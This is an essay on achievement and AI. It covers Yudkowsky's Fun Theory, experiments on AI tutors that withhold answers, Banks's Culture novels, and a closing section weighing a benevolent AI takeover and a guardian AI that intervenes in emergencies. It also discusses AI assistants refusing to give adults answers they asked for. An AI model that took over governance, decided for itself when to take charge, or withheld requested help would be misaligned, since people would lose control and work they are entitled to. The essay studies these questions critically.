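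A further objection is that an AI that can forecast everything would foresee how each person would fare under any set of rules, so by choosing the rules it would still be choosing the outcomes. This would be a serious problem if the AI could write a separate rule for each person. But if a tax system has only ten rates and thresholds, the AI cannot adjust them to give each of eight billion people a particular income. It can make people richer on the whole, but it cannot arrange for you to have a million dollars without changing what happens to nearly everyone else. Requiring the rules to be simple and universal therefore limits the AI's control over individual outcomes, as well as making the rules easier to understand.

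But the rules may have to be more complicated than that. Gravity acts on anything with mass, but a rule that prevented accidental deaths would have to distinguish accidents from suicides and from risks people took on purpose. One reader worries that such rules would need an intelligence to apply them, so people would be living under an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky replies that complicated rules can still be predictable. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but most people find judges easier to predict because judges think in ways similar to their own.

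He concedes that modern law fails his test. He would like all of it to be short enough for one person to read in a month while still getting eight hours' sleep a night. His readers disagree about whether this is possible. One says the best tax code would take about a page, and another answers that it would take longer than that just to define income. An AI that matched people's earnings would also have to define income, and decide, for example, whether the gift of a boat counts. It could tell anyone who asked how the rules applied to her case, as long as it gave everyone in the same position the same answer.

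Yudkowsky's legal analogy also has a drawback. A reader complains that courts that put predictability ahead of correcting their errors will repeat their mistakes, so they should not claim to provide justice. If the AI's rules overlooked a rare disease, an AI that never made exceptions would let the patients die. It would do much better to change the rule for everyone with the disease and announce the change, as parliaments do. People would be slightly less certain about the future, but few people plan a career around a disease staying incurable.

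### Alicorn's flute

Even excellent rules would still be chosen by somebody else. One reader wants "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up". He would also like an occasional rest somewhere easier. He would welcome a challenge if he had asked for it, and wonders if he could ask the AI to challenge him as a good parent would.

Yudkowsky's summary of the series, *31 Laws of Fun*, seems less concerned with asking. One of its laws notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors whittled their own flutes and played their own music, and recommends that people in a good future do interesting things for themselves, with their own bodies and brains and tools they understand how to build. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) asks what happens if she wants to play the flute now but isn't due to whittle one until century seventeen. She adds in a comment that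 she doesn't want to eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah while she works out how to fire pots to cook in.

Her main objection is that this kind of difficulty is artificial. If she were in trouble and knew an AI could get her out of it, she would resent the AI for making her struggle, as she used to resent busywork at school. She plans to make her own butter one day, but she is glad she doesn't have to do it every time she wants scrambled eggs. Similarly, if somebody else knows the answer and won't tell her, she thinks her ignorance is a fake problem.

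Some replies to Alicorn miss her point. RolfAndreassen, a commenter, answers her question about the flute by saying that a utopia need not give people everything they want. Another commenter replies that it must then give them something better, and that he would be very irritated if anyone forced him to solve a problem he didn't want to solve. Vladimir Nesov says Yudkowsky meant his laws only to teach people to notice what is wrong with other people's utopias, not as rules for an AI to enforce. This defends Yudkowsky well, but it doesn't tell us whether an AI may impose challenges on people.

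Theories of achievement differ on how much Alicorn would achieve if someone else made her whittle a flute. On Bradford's account, whittling it could be an achievement no matter how much she hated the work. Hurka would give it less credit because, like his farmer without a machine, she would not love the difficulty. She would also lose an afternoon of playing the flute well, which is difficult too. An AI that cared only about the amount of achievement would therefore have no clear reason to make her whittle the flute.

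Perhaps the AI could work out what suits each person. Will Sawin, another commenter, suggests that if Alicorn only wants to play the flute, she could start with one and earn all her other rewards by playing it. He points out that the AI could adapt the rules to individuals without letting them choose the rules. This would help accommodate the variety of human tastes, which Alicorn thinks Yudkowsky underestimates. She dislikes surprises so much that her only response to his law about pleasant surprises is a scream. AdeleneDawner says in her defence that people who are unusual in some way are not rare.

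But if the AI keeps adjusting the difficulty to suit you, it may recreate the problem with the top-up. Suppose a tennis robot always plays just badly enough for you to win half the points. If you practise your serve for a year, you will still win half the points. The practice isn't wasted, because your serve is better, but it has no effect on the score. If you wanted to win more often, a robot with ten fixed levels to choose from would be better.

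A commenter called Bugmaster proposes that a utopia should let people limit their own abilities for a while, but never impose limits on them. You could switch off your flying device to climb a mountain, as long as you could switch it back on instantly. Alicorn agrees with him.

### The corridor beside the game

Yudkowsky might disagree, because he thinks an easy way out can spoil a challenge even if nobody takes it. In *Harmful Options* (2008), he imagines a computer game with a side passage that leads past all the enemies to the end of the level and contains everything you could have won by fighting. You can always see it out of the corner of your eye. He expects the game would be less fun even for a player who never used the passage. He also imagines a devil who ruins someone's life just by offering wishes that the person always refuses.

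If he is right, a helicopter parked at the foot of Everest may take something from a climber after all. His evidence is not very strong. He relies partly on psychological research into whether people are less satisfied when they have more choices, and one of his readers later linked to a report that the effect is not robust. Readers who play computer games give more helpful examples. One, who plays the fantasy game Skyrim on a hard setting, is tempted to make it easier after every difficult battle but finds it more satisfying overall than playing on an easy one. Another says that players of Deus Ex: Human Revolution can get around almost every obstacle by crawling through ventilation ducts, which undermines an otherwise well-designed game.

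These players may disagree because the ducts are part of the game, whereas the difficulty setting is in a menu outside it. A player who wants to get into a locked building has to ignore the duct beside the door, and it is unclear whether using it would be cheating. Climbers are in a better position, since everybody knows that a helicopter ride is not a climb. An AI's help might do less damage if people had equally clear ideas about when using it would defeat the purpose.

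Some options do far more harm than spoiling a game. Another Yudkowsky essay, "Devil's Offers" (summarized in *31 Laws of Fun*), discusses a future society in a John C. Wright novel where machines will give adults almost anything they ask for, including changes to their own minds, and nobody may stop a person from harming himself. Someone who gives in to temptation once, in a bad mood, may permanently destroy his own judgement. Yudkowsky thinks this society would be dangerous for human beings because they would have to be strong at every moment of their lives.

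He would prefer that the machines not offer such things. People could still alter their own brains, but they would have to learn the neuroscience and make the tools themselves, and the more dangerous the change, the less help they would get. He hopes that by the time someone can build a dangerous tool, she will know better than to hurt herself with it. Gravity also limits what people can do, but nobody calls it tyranny, and people who study hard enough can build a spaceship.

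This reason for an AI to hold back does not depend on the value of achievement, though people who taught themselves neuroscience would achieve something too. But skill and good judgement do not always go together. A brilliant chemistry student can make a dangerous drug at twenty and be foolish enough to take it. A sensible woman of sixty who wanted a mild version for her back pain might never learn how to make it. To protect people from rash decisions, the AI would do better to make them wait a month and ask again.

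The comparison with gravity also leaves out Alicorn's concern that if people in a utopia cannot have something, they will know that this is somebody's fault. We put up with gravity partly because nobody could have decided otherwise. If one chemist refuses to make you a drug, she isn't forcing you to do without it, because you can ask another. But if an AI had taken over the world, controlled every laboratory and refused to help, you would have nobody else to ask, and its refusal would work much like a ban.

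In a comment on *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky says that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He makes an exception for parents and children, and suggests that things may be different for minds far beyond ours. A superintelligence might well know better than we do which choices would harm us, but it could usually ask us beforehand, in a calm moment, which temptations to keep out of our way. A man who knows that he gives up too easily could tell it to make him wait a week whenever he asks for help with his novel. He would then face a real obstacle, with a way out that he could not take on a whim.

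That would suit Alicorn, who could ask to have no obstacles and get her flute today. It might not entirely suit a neighbour who wants to whittle his own, since he would walk past a shop full of better flutes every morning. He can't fairly ask her to go without a flute to make his feel more necessary, but he could move to a village where everyone has agreed not to sell flutes.

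## AI tutors that withhold the answer

Some AI tutors already hold back in a small way. If a student asks for the solution to an equation, the tutor gives her a hint or asks what she has tried, although it could solve the equation at once. Nobody is much worse off if she takes ten minutes longer, so holding back does far less harm here than it would if the problem were curing a disease. Researchers can also compare her with students whose tutor told them the answer.

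### The Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

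The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The second group also had a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give the answer to anyone who asked. The third group had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and never the full solution. For each tool, the table shows the control group's average plus the tool's estimated effect.

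| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam, so the hints avoided the harm but did not teach students more than a textbook did. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the 2025 journal version, gives the same percentages.

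The researchers think most students using the plain chatbot copied its answers without trying to follow them. In every session, the students' most common opening messages were the text of the question and requests like "what is the answer?" The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, because the researchers found no sign that students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it had tended to use the wrong method.

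Students in both AI groups misjudged how well they had done. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with the hint-giving tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

The experiment cannot show how much of the tutor's advantage came from withholding answers. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, so it gave better advice than the plain chatbot as well as fewer answers.

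### Fractions and a programming library

A chatbot that always gives correct answers can still leave people less able to work alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 American adults, some of whom had an assistant that was given the correct solution to each problem in advance. In one experiment, 585 people did a series of fraction problems, and those with the assistant lost it without warning before the last three. They solved 71 per cent of those three problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had the assistant, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

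A similar experiment on reading comprehension, with 168 people, found a gap about twice as large (76 per cent against 89). An earlier experiment on fractions also found a larger gap, but probably exaggerated it because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with an assistant could meet that requirement by copying the assistant's answers.

Liu and colleagues also found that people who had lost the assistant skipped more problems. In the reading experiment they skipped 8 per cent, against 1 per cent in the control group. In the experiment with 585 people they skipped 10 per cent, against 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers take skipping as a sign that people have become less persistent. But participants earned the same whether they answered or skipped, so some may have skipped because they were annoyed at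 losing a helper that had been solving the problems for them. Nobody tested them again the next day, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

People who had used the assistant for hints solved 76 per cent of the last three fraction problems, against 65 per cent for people who had used it for answers. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, this difference may not show that withholding answers helps. Those who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. People who turn down help probably differ from others in ways that three easy questions at the start did not detect.

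Professionals can also learn less when an AI gives them the answer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs using a code library new to them, and gave half an AI assistant that could write all the code. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The engineers with the assistant finished the programs about two minutes faster, but this could have been chance.

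Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that four engineers who let the assistant write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and again people chose their own approach. But the two who questioned the assistant about its code got the answer first and still seem to have learned a lot, so withholding the answer may not be the only way to make people think.

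An older experiment with 274 people also suggests that AI help need not hinder learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports gains of 17 per cent for people who practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, and under 2 per cent for people who had no help. Unlike the Turkish students, the people who had AI help learned more than those who didn't.

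A tutor could make help slightly inconvenient to get, rather than giving the answer freely or refusing it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked an AI for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. A tutor that made students wait a minute for each hint might therefore get them to try harder without denying them the hint.

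All these experiments were short or covered only part of a course. Companies that run chatbots can see what millions of people ask for, but not what those people could have done alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this gap but does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Boredom and being in charge

Help can also change how people feel about working without it. In 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues published four experiments in *Scientific Reports* in which about 3,500 participants did office tasks such as drafting an email or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone, while others did both alone. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports that after people had used ChatGPT, their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the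 work for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. The size of these changes is hard to judge, because percentages of a questionnaire score depend on how the questionnaire assigns points. According to Shen and Tamkin, ChatGPT improved people's work on the first task but not on the next.

Wu and colleagues think people lost interest because they no longer felt fully in charge of what they produced. Similarly, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that writers who are passive in the early creative stages of a project may be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. To help a novelist enjoy her work, an AI might therefore let her invent the plot and offer to check her spelling.

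Other studies find that AI makes people more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* describes several, including an eight-week trial in which Chinese university students became more motivated to learn a language after using Duolingo and similar tools. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* found that primary school pupils had more intrinsic motivation to read after a science activity that used AI than after a traditional one, but the study took place in one school and did not assign pupils at random. These results may also be compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, since a child who loves reading with an AI that answers her questions could still be bored by an ordinary book.

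### Learning it and having done it

A tutor might withhold an answer for an instrumental reason, so that the student learns a skill she will need later. It might also do so to let her solve the problem herself, which matters even without later benefits if achievement is valuable for its own sake.

The same hint usually serves both learning and achievement, but not always. Suppose a retired bus driver takes an evening class in geometry. He will never use any of it and will have forgotten most of it by the summer. On the last evening, he is close to finding a proof. If the tutor shows it to him, he loses little knowledge that he would have kept, but he loses the chance to find the proof himself. If the tutor should keep quiet, the reason is to preserve that chance rather than to help him learn.

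The experiments on skill measure only learning, by testing how well people do afterwards without help. If some way of giving students the answers taught them as much as hints do, these experiments would no longer give a tutor any reason to withhold answers, but the bus driver would still have a reason to want his tutor to withhold them.

The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish study may have produced the most achievement in the classroom, even though its students did no better in the exam than those with only textbooks. During practice, the students with only textbooks earned just 28 per cent of the marks, so they must have failed at much of what they tried, and a failed attempt is not an achievement. Students with hints earned 65 per cent. The tutor deserves some of the credit, since it told students if their answers were right and sometimes suggested the next step. But a student who reaches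 the solution after two hints has probably achieved more than one who copied it or gave up.

To test this, researchers would need to measure how much of each solution was the student's own. On von Kriegstein's view, that depends on how much effort she made and how far it raised her chance of success. Researchers could estimate the effect of her effort by giving the same problem and hints to similar students and counting how many solved it. If nearly all did, the hints had left little for the student to do. Researchers could not judge this from the finished solution alone. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI although only one has acquired the skill.

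That experiment would measure how much people achieved, but not whether achievement is good for its own sake. To try to find out whether people think it is, researchers could promise participants that they will learn just as much and enjoy themselves just as much whether they solve a puzzle or read the solution. They could then ask participants which they would prefer, and how much money or time they would give up to solve it themselves. If most people would give up nothing, those who believe achievement is good for its own sake should be less confident that their intuitions are widely shared. But even if everyone preferred to solve the puzzle, a hedonist could reply that people are used to enjoying success and don't really believe the promise.

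A questionnaire about ownership would be less useful, because people can feel that they solved a problem when they didn't. A student whose tutor secretly corrected her mistakes might be very proud of her solution. We would learn more by telling her afterwards what the tutor had done and asking if she minded. If she did mind, even though she had enjoyed herself and learned just as much, she would seem to care about something besides pleasure and learning.

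### Adults who only want the answer

The hint-giving tutor in Turkey had instructions to give the full solution "in no circumstances" and to ignore students who tried to persuade it otherwise. That seems acceptable in a mathematics lesson, because the students were there to learn, their teachers had helped to design the tutor, and teachers often refuse to tell children the answer. The same rule would be insufferable in an assistant for adults. For example, a woman who asks an AI to work out the tax on her late mother's house doesn't want to be asked what she has tried so far.

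Companies can deal with this by offering a separate mode for people who want to learn. Anthropic mentions three examples: Study Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Anthropic's own programming assistant, Claude Code. A separate mode lets the woman with the tax question get her answer while a student gets a lesson. But it helps less when a student knows she ought to learn but is tired, because at home she can ask another chatbot once she is fed up with hints. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another staff member watched to make sure that nobody opened a different program.

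For this reason, Liu and colleagues think that tutors that only ask questions, or limits on how long people use AI, would help only a little. They want companies to build assistants that give weight to what people will be able to do without them, and they compare a good assistant to a mentor who knows when not to help. In their example, a student keeps asking a mentor to solve coding problems, and the mentor eventually realizes that he isn't learning. She talks with him about why practice matters, rather than refusing to help. An AI could do the same with an adult by asking once whether he wants to learn how to do something or just wants it done, and accepting his answer.

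The AI could also consider whether he would approve of relying on it if he thought it over calmly. A man who has an AI translate his landlord's letters during a month abroad probably would. If he had moved there for good and hoped to make friends, he might not. He could also be wrong about what he is losing by relying on the AI, like the students who didn't realize that the chatbot had taught them less. The AI could suggest that he try a letter by himself now and then to see whether his reading is improving. This would give him a reason to change his mind without making the decision for him.

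An adult's own wishes matter less when other people depend on his skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers with the AI assistant fell furthest behind on questions about finding mistakes in code, which is what they would need to do if an AI wrote a hospital's software. Their employer could reasonably require them to practise without it. Bastani and colleagues mention a precedent from aviation, where American regulators advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly safely if it failed. This reason for practising is instrumental and depends on autopilots being fallible. If they never failed, passengers would not need a pilot who could land the plane by hand, and she would have to decide whether the skill was worth the practice.

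## Banks's Culture: a society run well by machines

The Culture is an interstellar society in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Artificial superintelligences called Minds run its ships and most of its worlds, and they do it very well. Nobody is poor or has to work. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture as a utopia that may itself contain grounds for criticism. One is that its people have nearly everything they want but, like a pilot whose autopilot never fails, are not needed.

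### Passengers and pets

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society of about thirty trillion people, who usually live for three and a half to four centuries. They can switch off pain, and glands in their brains release drugs on command. They have manners but no laws. Machines too simple to be conscious run the factories, so people work only as a hobby. Banks writes that people on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", because the ship's Mind could fly it without them.

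Banks thought this would cause trouble even in a utopia. People hate to feel exploited, he says, "but they also hate to feel useless". One remedy is to adjust the jobs. If a factory needs intelligent supervision, the Culture can match the amount of supervision to the number of people who want to do it. But if the factory would run just as well with half as many supervisors, it doesn't need the other half, however much they enjoy the work.

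According to a passage in *Consider Phlebas*, the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", which its machines share with its people. The Culture's main remedy is Contact, the section that studies less advanced civilizations and sometimes interferes in their history, openly or in secret, to make it go better. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage and discusses this remedy in his essay *Amputation of Destiny*.

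Few people work for Contact. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, recommends the novels but finds their society worrying. In the Diary Of CEO interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he said that only 0.001 per cent of the population has a purpose and everyone else is desperate to join them. His percentage is presumably a guess, but it would still come to 300 million people. Banks is milder, saying that people would find a life of pure enjoyment "slightly empty" and that Contact's good works let them feel "vicariously useful".

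Feeling vicariously useful is quite different from being useful. A woman may be proud that her country has sent doctors to an epidemic, but if she did nothing to train, choose or pay for them, she has not helped anybody. In the Culture she could not even help pay for them, because it has no money.

Even the people Contact employs may misunderstand their own role. In *The Player of Games*, the Culture novel that Yudkowsky recommends reading first, a bored champion of board games travels to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through a game. He plays brilliantly and the empire falls, but the Minds had manipulated him into going and had planned from the start to use him against the empire. His games were difficult and he won them himself, so on Bradford's account he achieved something. But bringing down the empire was mostly the Minds' achievement, because he did not know he was doing it.

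One of Yudkowsky's readers thinks that people would be useful to the Minds anyway, for the same reason that rich countries gain by trading with poor ones. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a person can make one of either. If the person makes a widget, the Mind has slightly more time for gadgets, so they produce more together. Another reader answers that keeping a person alive takes resources. If the same resources could run a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, whereas a Mind and a person could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Even if the first reader is right, it would be hard for people to build their lives around contributing so little.

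### The extra lion

Yudkowsky compares the Culture to Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan fight the White Witch, but Aslan had begun to gather an army before they arrived, and he defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the children are "just along for the ride", and that the plot would make more sense if they had led the army themselves. He thinks the Culture has the same fault, because the Minds have taken the role of main character from the people.

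Yudkowsky's complaint is that the Minds make people minor characters, which would still be true if a law stopped the Minds from using people as pawns, as they do in the novels. He asks his readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. An imagined opponent objects that nobody could have those things without them. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds are then a necessary evil. This is fair, but it leaves open whether the evil is worth accepting, and most people would probably accept it to live for four hundred years in perfect health.

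One reader says he would not be the main character either way, so he doesn't mind who is, as long as the story continues. Almost everyone alive today could say the same, so Yudkowsky's complaint is more convincing if the main character is humanity as a whole. When a danger threatens Narnia or the Earth, it should be up to some of the people who live there to deal with it, even if most of the inhabitants only read about it afterwards.

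*Consider Phlebas* calls Contact's good works the Culture's "sole justification" for its easy life. Yudkowsky thinks this is wrong. If the life is good, it needs no justification, and if it isn't, somebody should change it. Rescue also ends when nobody is left to rescue, and if it were the only good thing in people's lives, there would be little point in rescuing them.

He leaves out the possibility that life in the Culture is good but could be better. Russell mentions volunteers at English hospices, who find it very rewarding to keep dying people company. Their lives may already have been good before they volunteered. A person in the Culture could likewise be glad to be alive and still wish she had something useful to do.

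Yudkowsky does not think the Minds could satisfy this wish by finding her a job. He says humans "need to be needed", and giving them "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash" will not work. This seems right about a job in Contact, where the aim is to help another civilization and a Mind would help it more, but wrong about the hospice, at least if the patients want human company.

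In *Look to Windward*, as one of Yudkowsky's readers remembers it, the famous composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind could, but it argues that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and compares him to someone who climbs a mountain when he could have flown to the top. That is a good answer for a composer who wants to write the music himself, but it would not help a woman who wanted to protect her city, because the Mind would already have made the city safe.

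A reader Yudkowsky addresses as Robin complains that essays like this one only list Yudkowsky's wishes. Yudkowsky replies that when people disagree about what is valuable for its own sake, he can do little more than describe cases that bring out the preference, as he did with Narnia. Philosophers use the climber and the experience machine in the same way. But someone who reads about the Culture and would love to live there can say that her reaction counts too.

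### Off the playing field

Yudkowsky suggests keeping minds greater than ours off people's "playing field" for now, though he does not want to ban them. Under his proposal, the first superintelligence would be a powerful process with no experiences, and not a person, partly because creating a new kind of conscious mind is a huge step that nobody could undo. He says he would not create a conscious superintelligence on his own authority, since that might "amputate someone else's destiny".

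A machine without experiences would not be a character in anyone's story, but it would still make people as unnecessary as they are in the Culture if it cured every disease and settled every war on request. A farmworker who loses his job to a combine harvester is not consoled by knowing that the harvester is unconscious. So the machine would also have to limit what it did, perhaps by giving people stable rules to live under and then leaving them alone.

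People could also become more intelligent. Citizens of the Culture live for centuries without getting any cleverer, and Yudkowsky thinks they ought to grow into Minds themselves, at whatever rate is best for their lives. They would then no longer be the Minds' pets, because they could do everything that a Mind can do.

Finally, people could create new minds that don't care about being overshadowed. Nobody would have to give up an existing desire, as the nurse who wanted to be needed would, but the new minds might still miss something good. The proposal also wouldn't help people who are already alive. One reader suggests creating large numbers of new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive today could stand out in a community of them. This would bring people a lot of admiration, but it wouldn't make a pianist play any better.

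Another reader thinks Yudkowsky has overlooked what the Minds are for. In his view, people who wanted power and glory have ruined every human civilization that has collapsed, and people need something like the Minds to protect them from one another. In Banks's notes, for example, the Culture diverts would-be emperors into complicated games, and if one flies off to make himself god of some backward planet, Contact follows him and stops him. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

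This is a good reason for people to want some protection, but it doesn't justify having the protector run the factories, write the laws and answer every question. The slap-drone only stops the murderer from killing again, and he is still free to spend the rest of his life writing symphonies.

The danger people pose to one another is also a threat to Yudkowsky's plan for them to grow. A reader, Zubon, points out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. If the machine helps her, she may make everyone else's efforts pointless, which the plan was supposed to prevent. If it refuses, it limits her intelligence because other people are not ready for her, which Zubon finds an odd moral stance.

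Yudkowsky replies that a single controlling system could isolate people who grow too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Suppose one woman doubles her abilities in every year that she experiences, while her sister takes ten years to do so. If the system ran the first woman's mind at a tenth of the usual speed, both would double their abilities every ten calendar years. He thinks such limits could help people who would otherwise have to grow faster than they liked to keep up with their rivals. But as another reader objects, people would care a great deal about how fast they ran. The slowed woman would experience only about five weeks for each year her sister lived, and the two would find it difficult to have a conversation.

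Whichever method the system used, it would need the power to restrain anyone who wanted to grow too quickly. Yudkowsky's alternative to the Minds therefore still includes something like a ruler, though one with much less to do.

### What no ruler can supply

An AI planning a benevolent takeover could promise people a life like the Culture's. If we objected that they would have nothing left to achieve, the AI could point to Ziller's symphonies. A better objection is that the takeover would take away something people can only do together.

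A people, like a person, can achieve things. Ending slavery in the British Empire took decades of petitions, boycotts and votes, as well as revolts by enslaved people. Governing a country well is another collective achievement. It is difficult because people who want incompatible things have to agree on laws and then obey them. It also takes competence, and it produces things like peace and honest courts.

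A cure for cancer is equally good for patients whoever finds it, but a people can have self-government only if they do the governing. An AI could give a country excellent laws, but imposing them would take away the people's chance to work out their own. Games could not make up for this, because even if a model parliament were as absorbing as a real one, its members would still live under laws that somebody else made.

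Leaving people to govern themselves also seems to do much less harm than leaving them to cure cancer, because nobody would have to stay ill for it. An AI could provide every cure, advise any minister who asked, and still let people decide how to pay for the hospitals.

A people's history may have a value of its own. A student who learns how her country got its constitution learns about something that people like her did, and that she can help to continue. Banks seems to agree. The Culture began when ships and habitats broke away from the states and corporations that controlled them, and it teaches its citizens that their easy life was "assiduously worked for in the past". If a machine had given the founders the whole society ready-made, the Culture would have no such story to teach. After an AI takeover, people would still have a history, but the AI would have done most of the important things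 in it.

This is probably the best argument from the value of achievement against benevolent takeover. Its main weakness is that it's hard to say what any one person would lose. In a country of fifty million voters, the result almost never depends on a single vote, so hardly any voter makes the kind of difference that Dietz thinks matters for well-being. A defender can reply that the result depends on the voters together, as a concert depends on the choir even if nobody would miss one singer. But many voters put much less effort into an election than a singer puts into a concert. So the argument works better for people who organize campaigns, sit on juries or run a union, and better for towns than for continents.

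It also gives an AI little reason to hold back where people do not govern themselves now. A prisoner in a dictator's labour camp has no share in governing, so he would lose none if an AI overthrew the dictator and ruled well.

The AI might suggest that people keep their votes, as they do in the Culture. Anyone there can call a referendum on any issue, and everyone the issue affects has one vote, including the machines. Machines usually carry out the decision, with people acting as go-betweens. Voters today also leave the details to officials, so the Culture's people may still be governing themselves. But Banks thought real planned economies had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens, and acting as a go-between does not seem to be decisive participation.

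A better question is what happens when people vote for something the Minds think foolish. On board ship, Banks says, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova. These guests seem to decide only what the ship lets them. The vote on war with the Idirans, an alien people, is more encouraging. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral and split from the Culture. People who can refuse to join a war have some control over their history, even if they rely on machines for most of what they know about the war.

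### A guardian who usually stays away

Human extinction would end all achievement, and a sufficiently thorough tyranny would leave people very little to achieve. So anyone who values achievement has a reason to prevent both, even if this makes people's achievements somewhat smaller. Letting people govern themselves can also get people killed, since governments start wars and cause famines, and those who die often had no say. This suggests a compromise in which an AI leaves people alone except in emergencies.

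Whether such a guardian would be worth having depends on how likely people are to die out without it and how much its presence would reduce the value of their achievements. Suppose that people without a guardian have a one-in-ten chance of dying out in each century, and that a guardian would remove this danger but make everything they did worth less as an achievement. Over ten centuries, people without a guardian could expect about 5.9 centuries of achievement, not counting the century in which they die out, while people with one would have all ten. The guardian would therefore increase the total value unless it reduced the value of each achievement by more than about 41 per cent. If the danger were one in a hundred per century, this limit would be about 5 per cent, and if it were one in a thousand, about half of one per cent.

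People who disagree about the guardian may simply disagree about how much danger humanity is in. The calculation also assumes that the guardian can be trusted. If it were as likely to destroy people as they were to destroy themselves, they would gain nothing from it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks how people could keep power forever over machines far more powerful than they are. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, an interview with Whitworth (2025), he compares a future with such machines to an aeroplane that the whole world boards and that never lands, which "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before."

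Russell has nevertheless suggested something like this guardian. He wants to build machines whose only purpose is to bring about the future people want, but which don't know at first what that is. They would learn from people's choices and be cautious when they were unsure. For example, a machine that didn't know what colour people wanted the sky to be would leave the sky alone.

He told The Diary Of A CEO that if people could not flourish alongside even perfectly designed machines of this kind, he thinks the machines would disappear, "because that's the best thing for us". "Maybe they would stay available for real ...", he added, such as a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth.

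Russell was speculating at length when he made this remark, not proposing a plan. He hopes for a "happy medium" in which people could use the machines' abilities and still face challenges. He compares the machines' departure to the moment when parents tell a child to tie her own shoelaces, but says that the analogy isn't perfect. Parents can expect their daughter to tie her shoes as well as they do before long, but people might never catch up with the machines unless they grew as Yudkowsky hopes. People would also lose more important help, such as medical care, whereas parents who stop tying their daughter's laces will still take her to hospital.

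### Who decides what counts

Nearly everyone would want the guardian to deflect an asteroid, but cancer is a harder case. If cancer had first appeared last January, everyone would call it an emergency. A guardian that responds only to threats to the whole species will let cancer patients die, while one that responds to any great and avoidable loss of life will have to intervene constantly.

If the guardian decides for itself what counts, it can take charge whenever it thinks best. The early Roman republic faced the same danger when it appointed a dictator in a crisis. Dictators normally served for no more than six months, and most gave up their power on time. Then in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A group of senators stabbed him to death within weeks, but people would not be able to stop a superintelligence that way.

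People could instead write the list of emergencies themselves and let the guardian act only in those emergencies or when two-thirds of the people asked it to. This would work for asteroids but less well for tyranny, because a tyrant would forbid the vote or fake the result. The guardian would then have to judge whether a vote had been free, and anyone whose vote it threw out would call that a coup.

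Some emergencies also happen too fast for a vote. Astronomers may see an asteroid years before it arrives, so the guardian could wait until somebody called it. But a few people might make a deadly virus in a small laboratory and release it the same week. To prevent that, the guardian would have to watch every laboratory in the world. The Culture gives a slap-drone only to somebody who has already killed, whereas the guardian would be watching biologists who had done nothing wrong.

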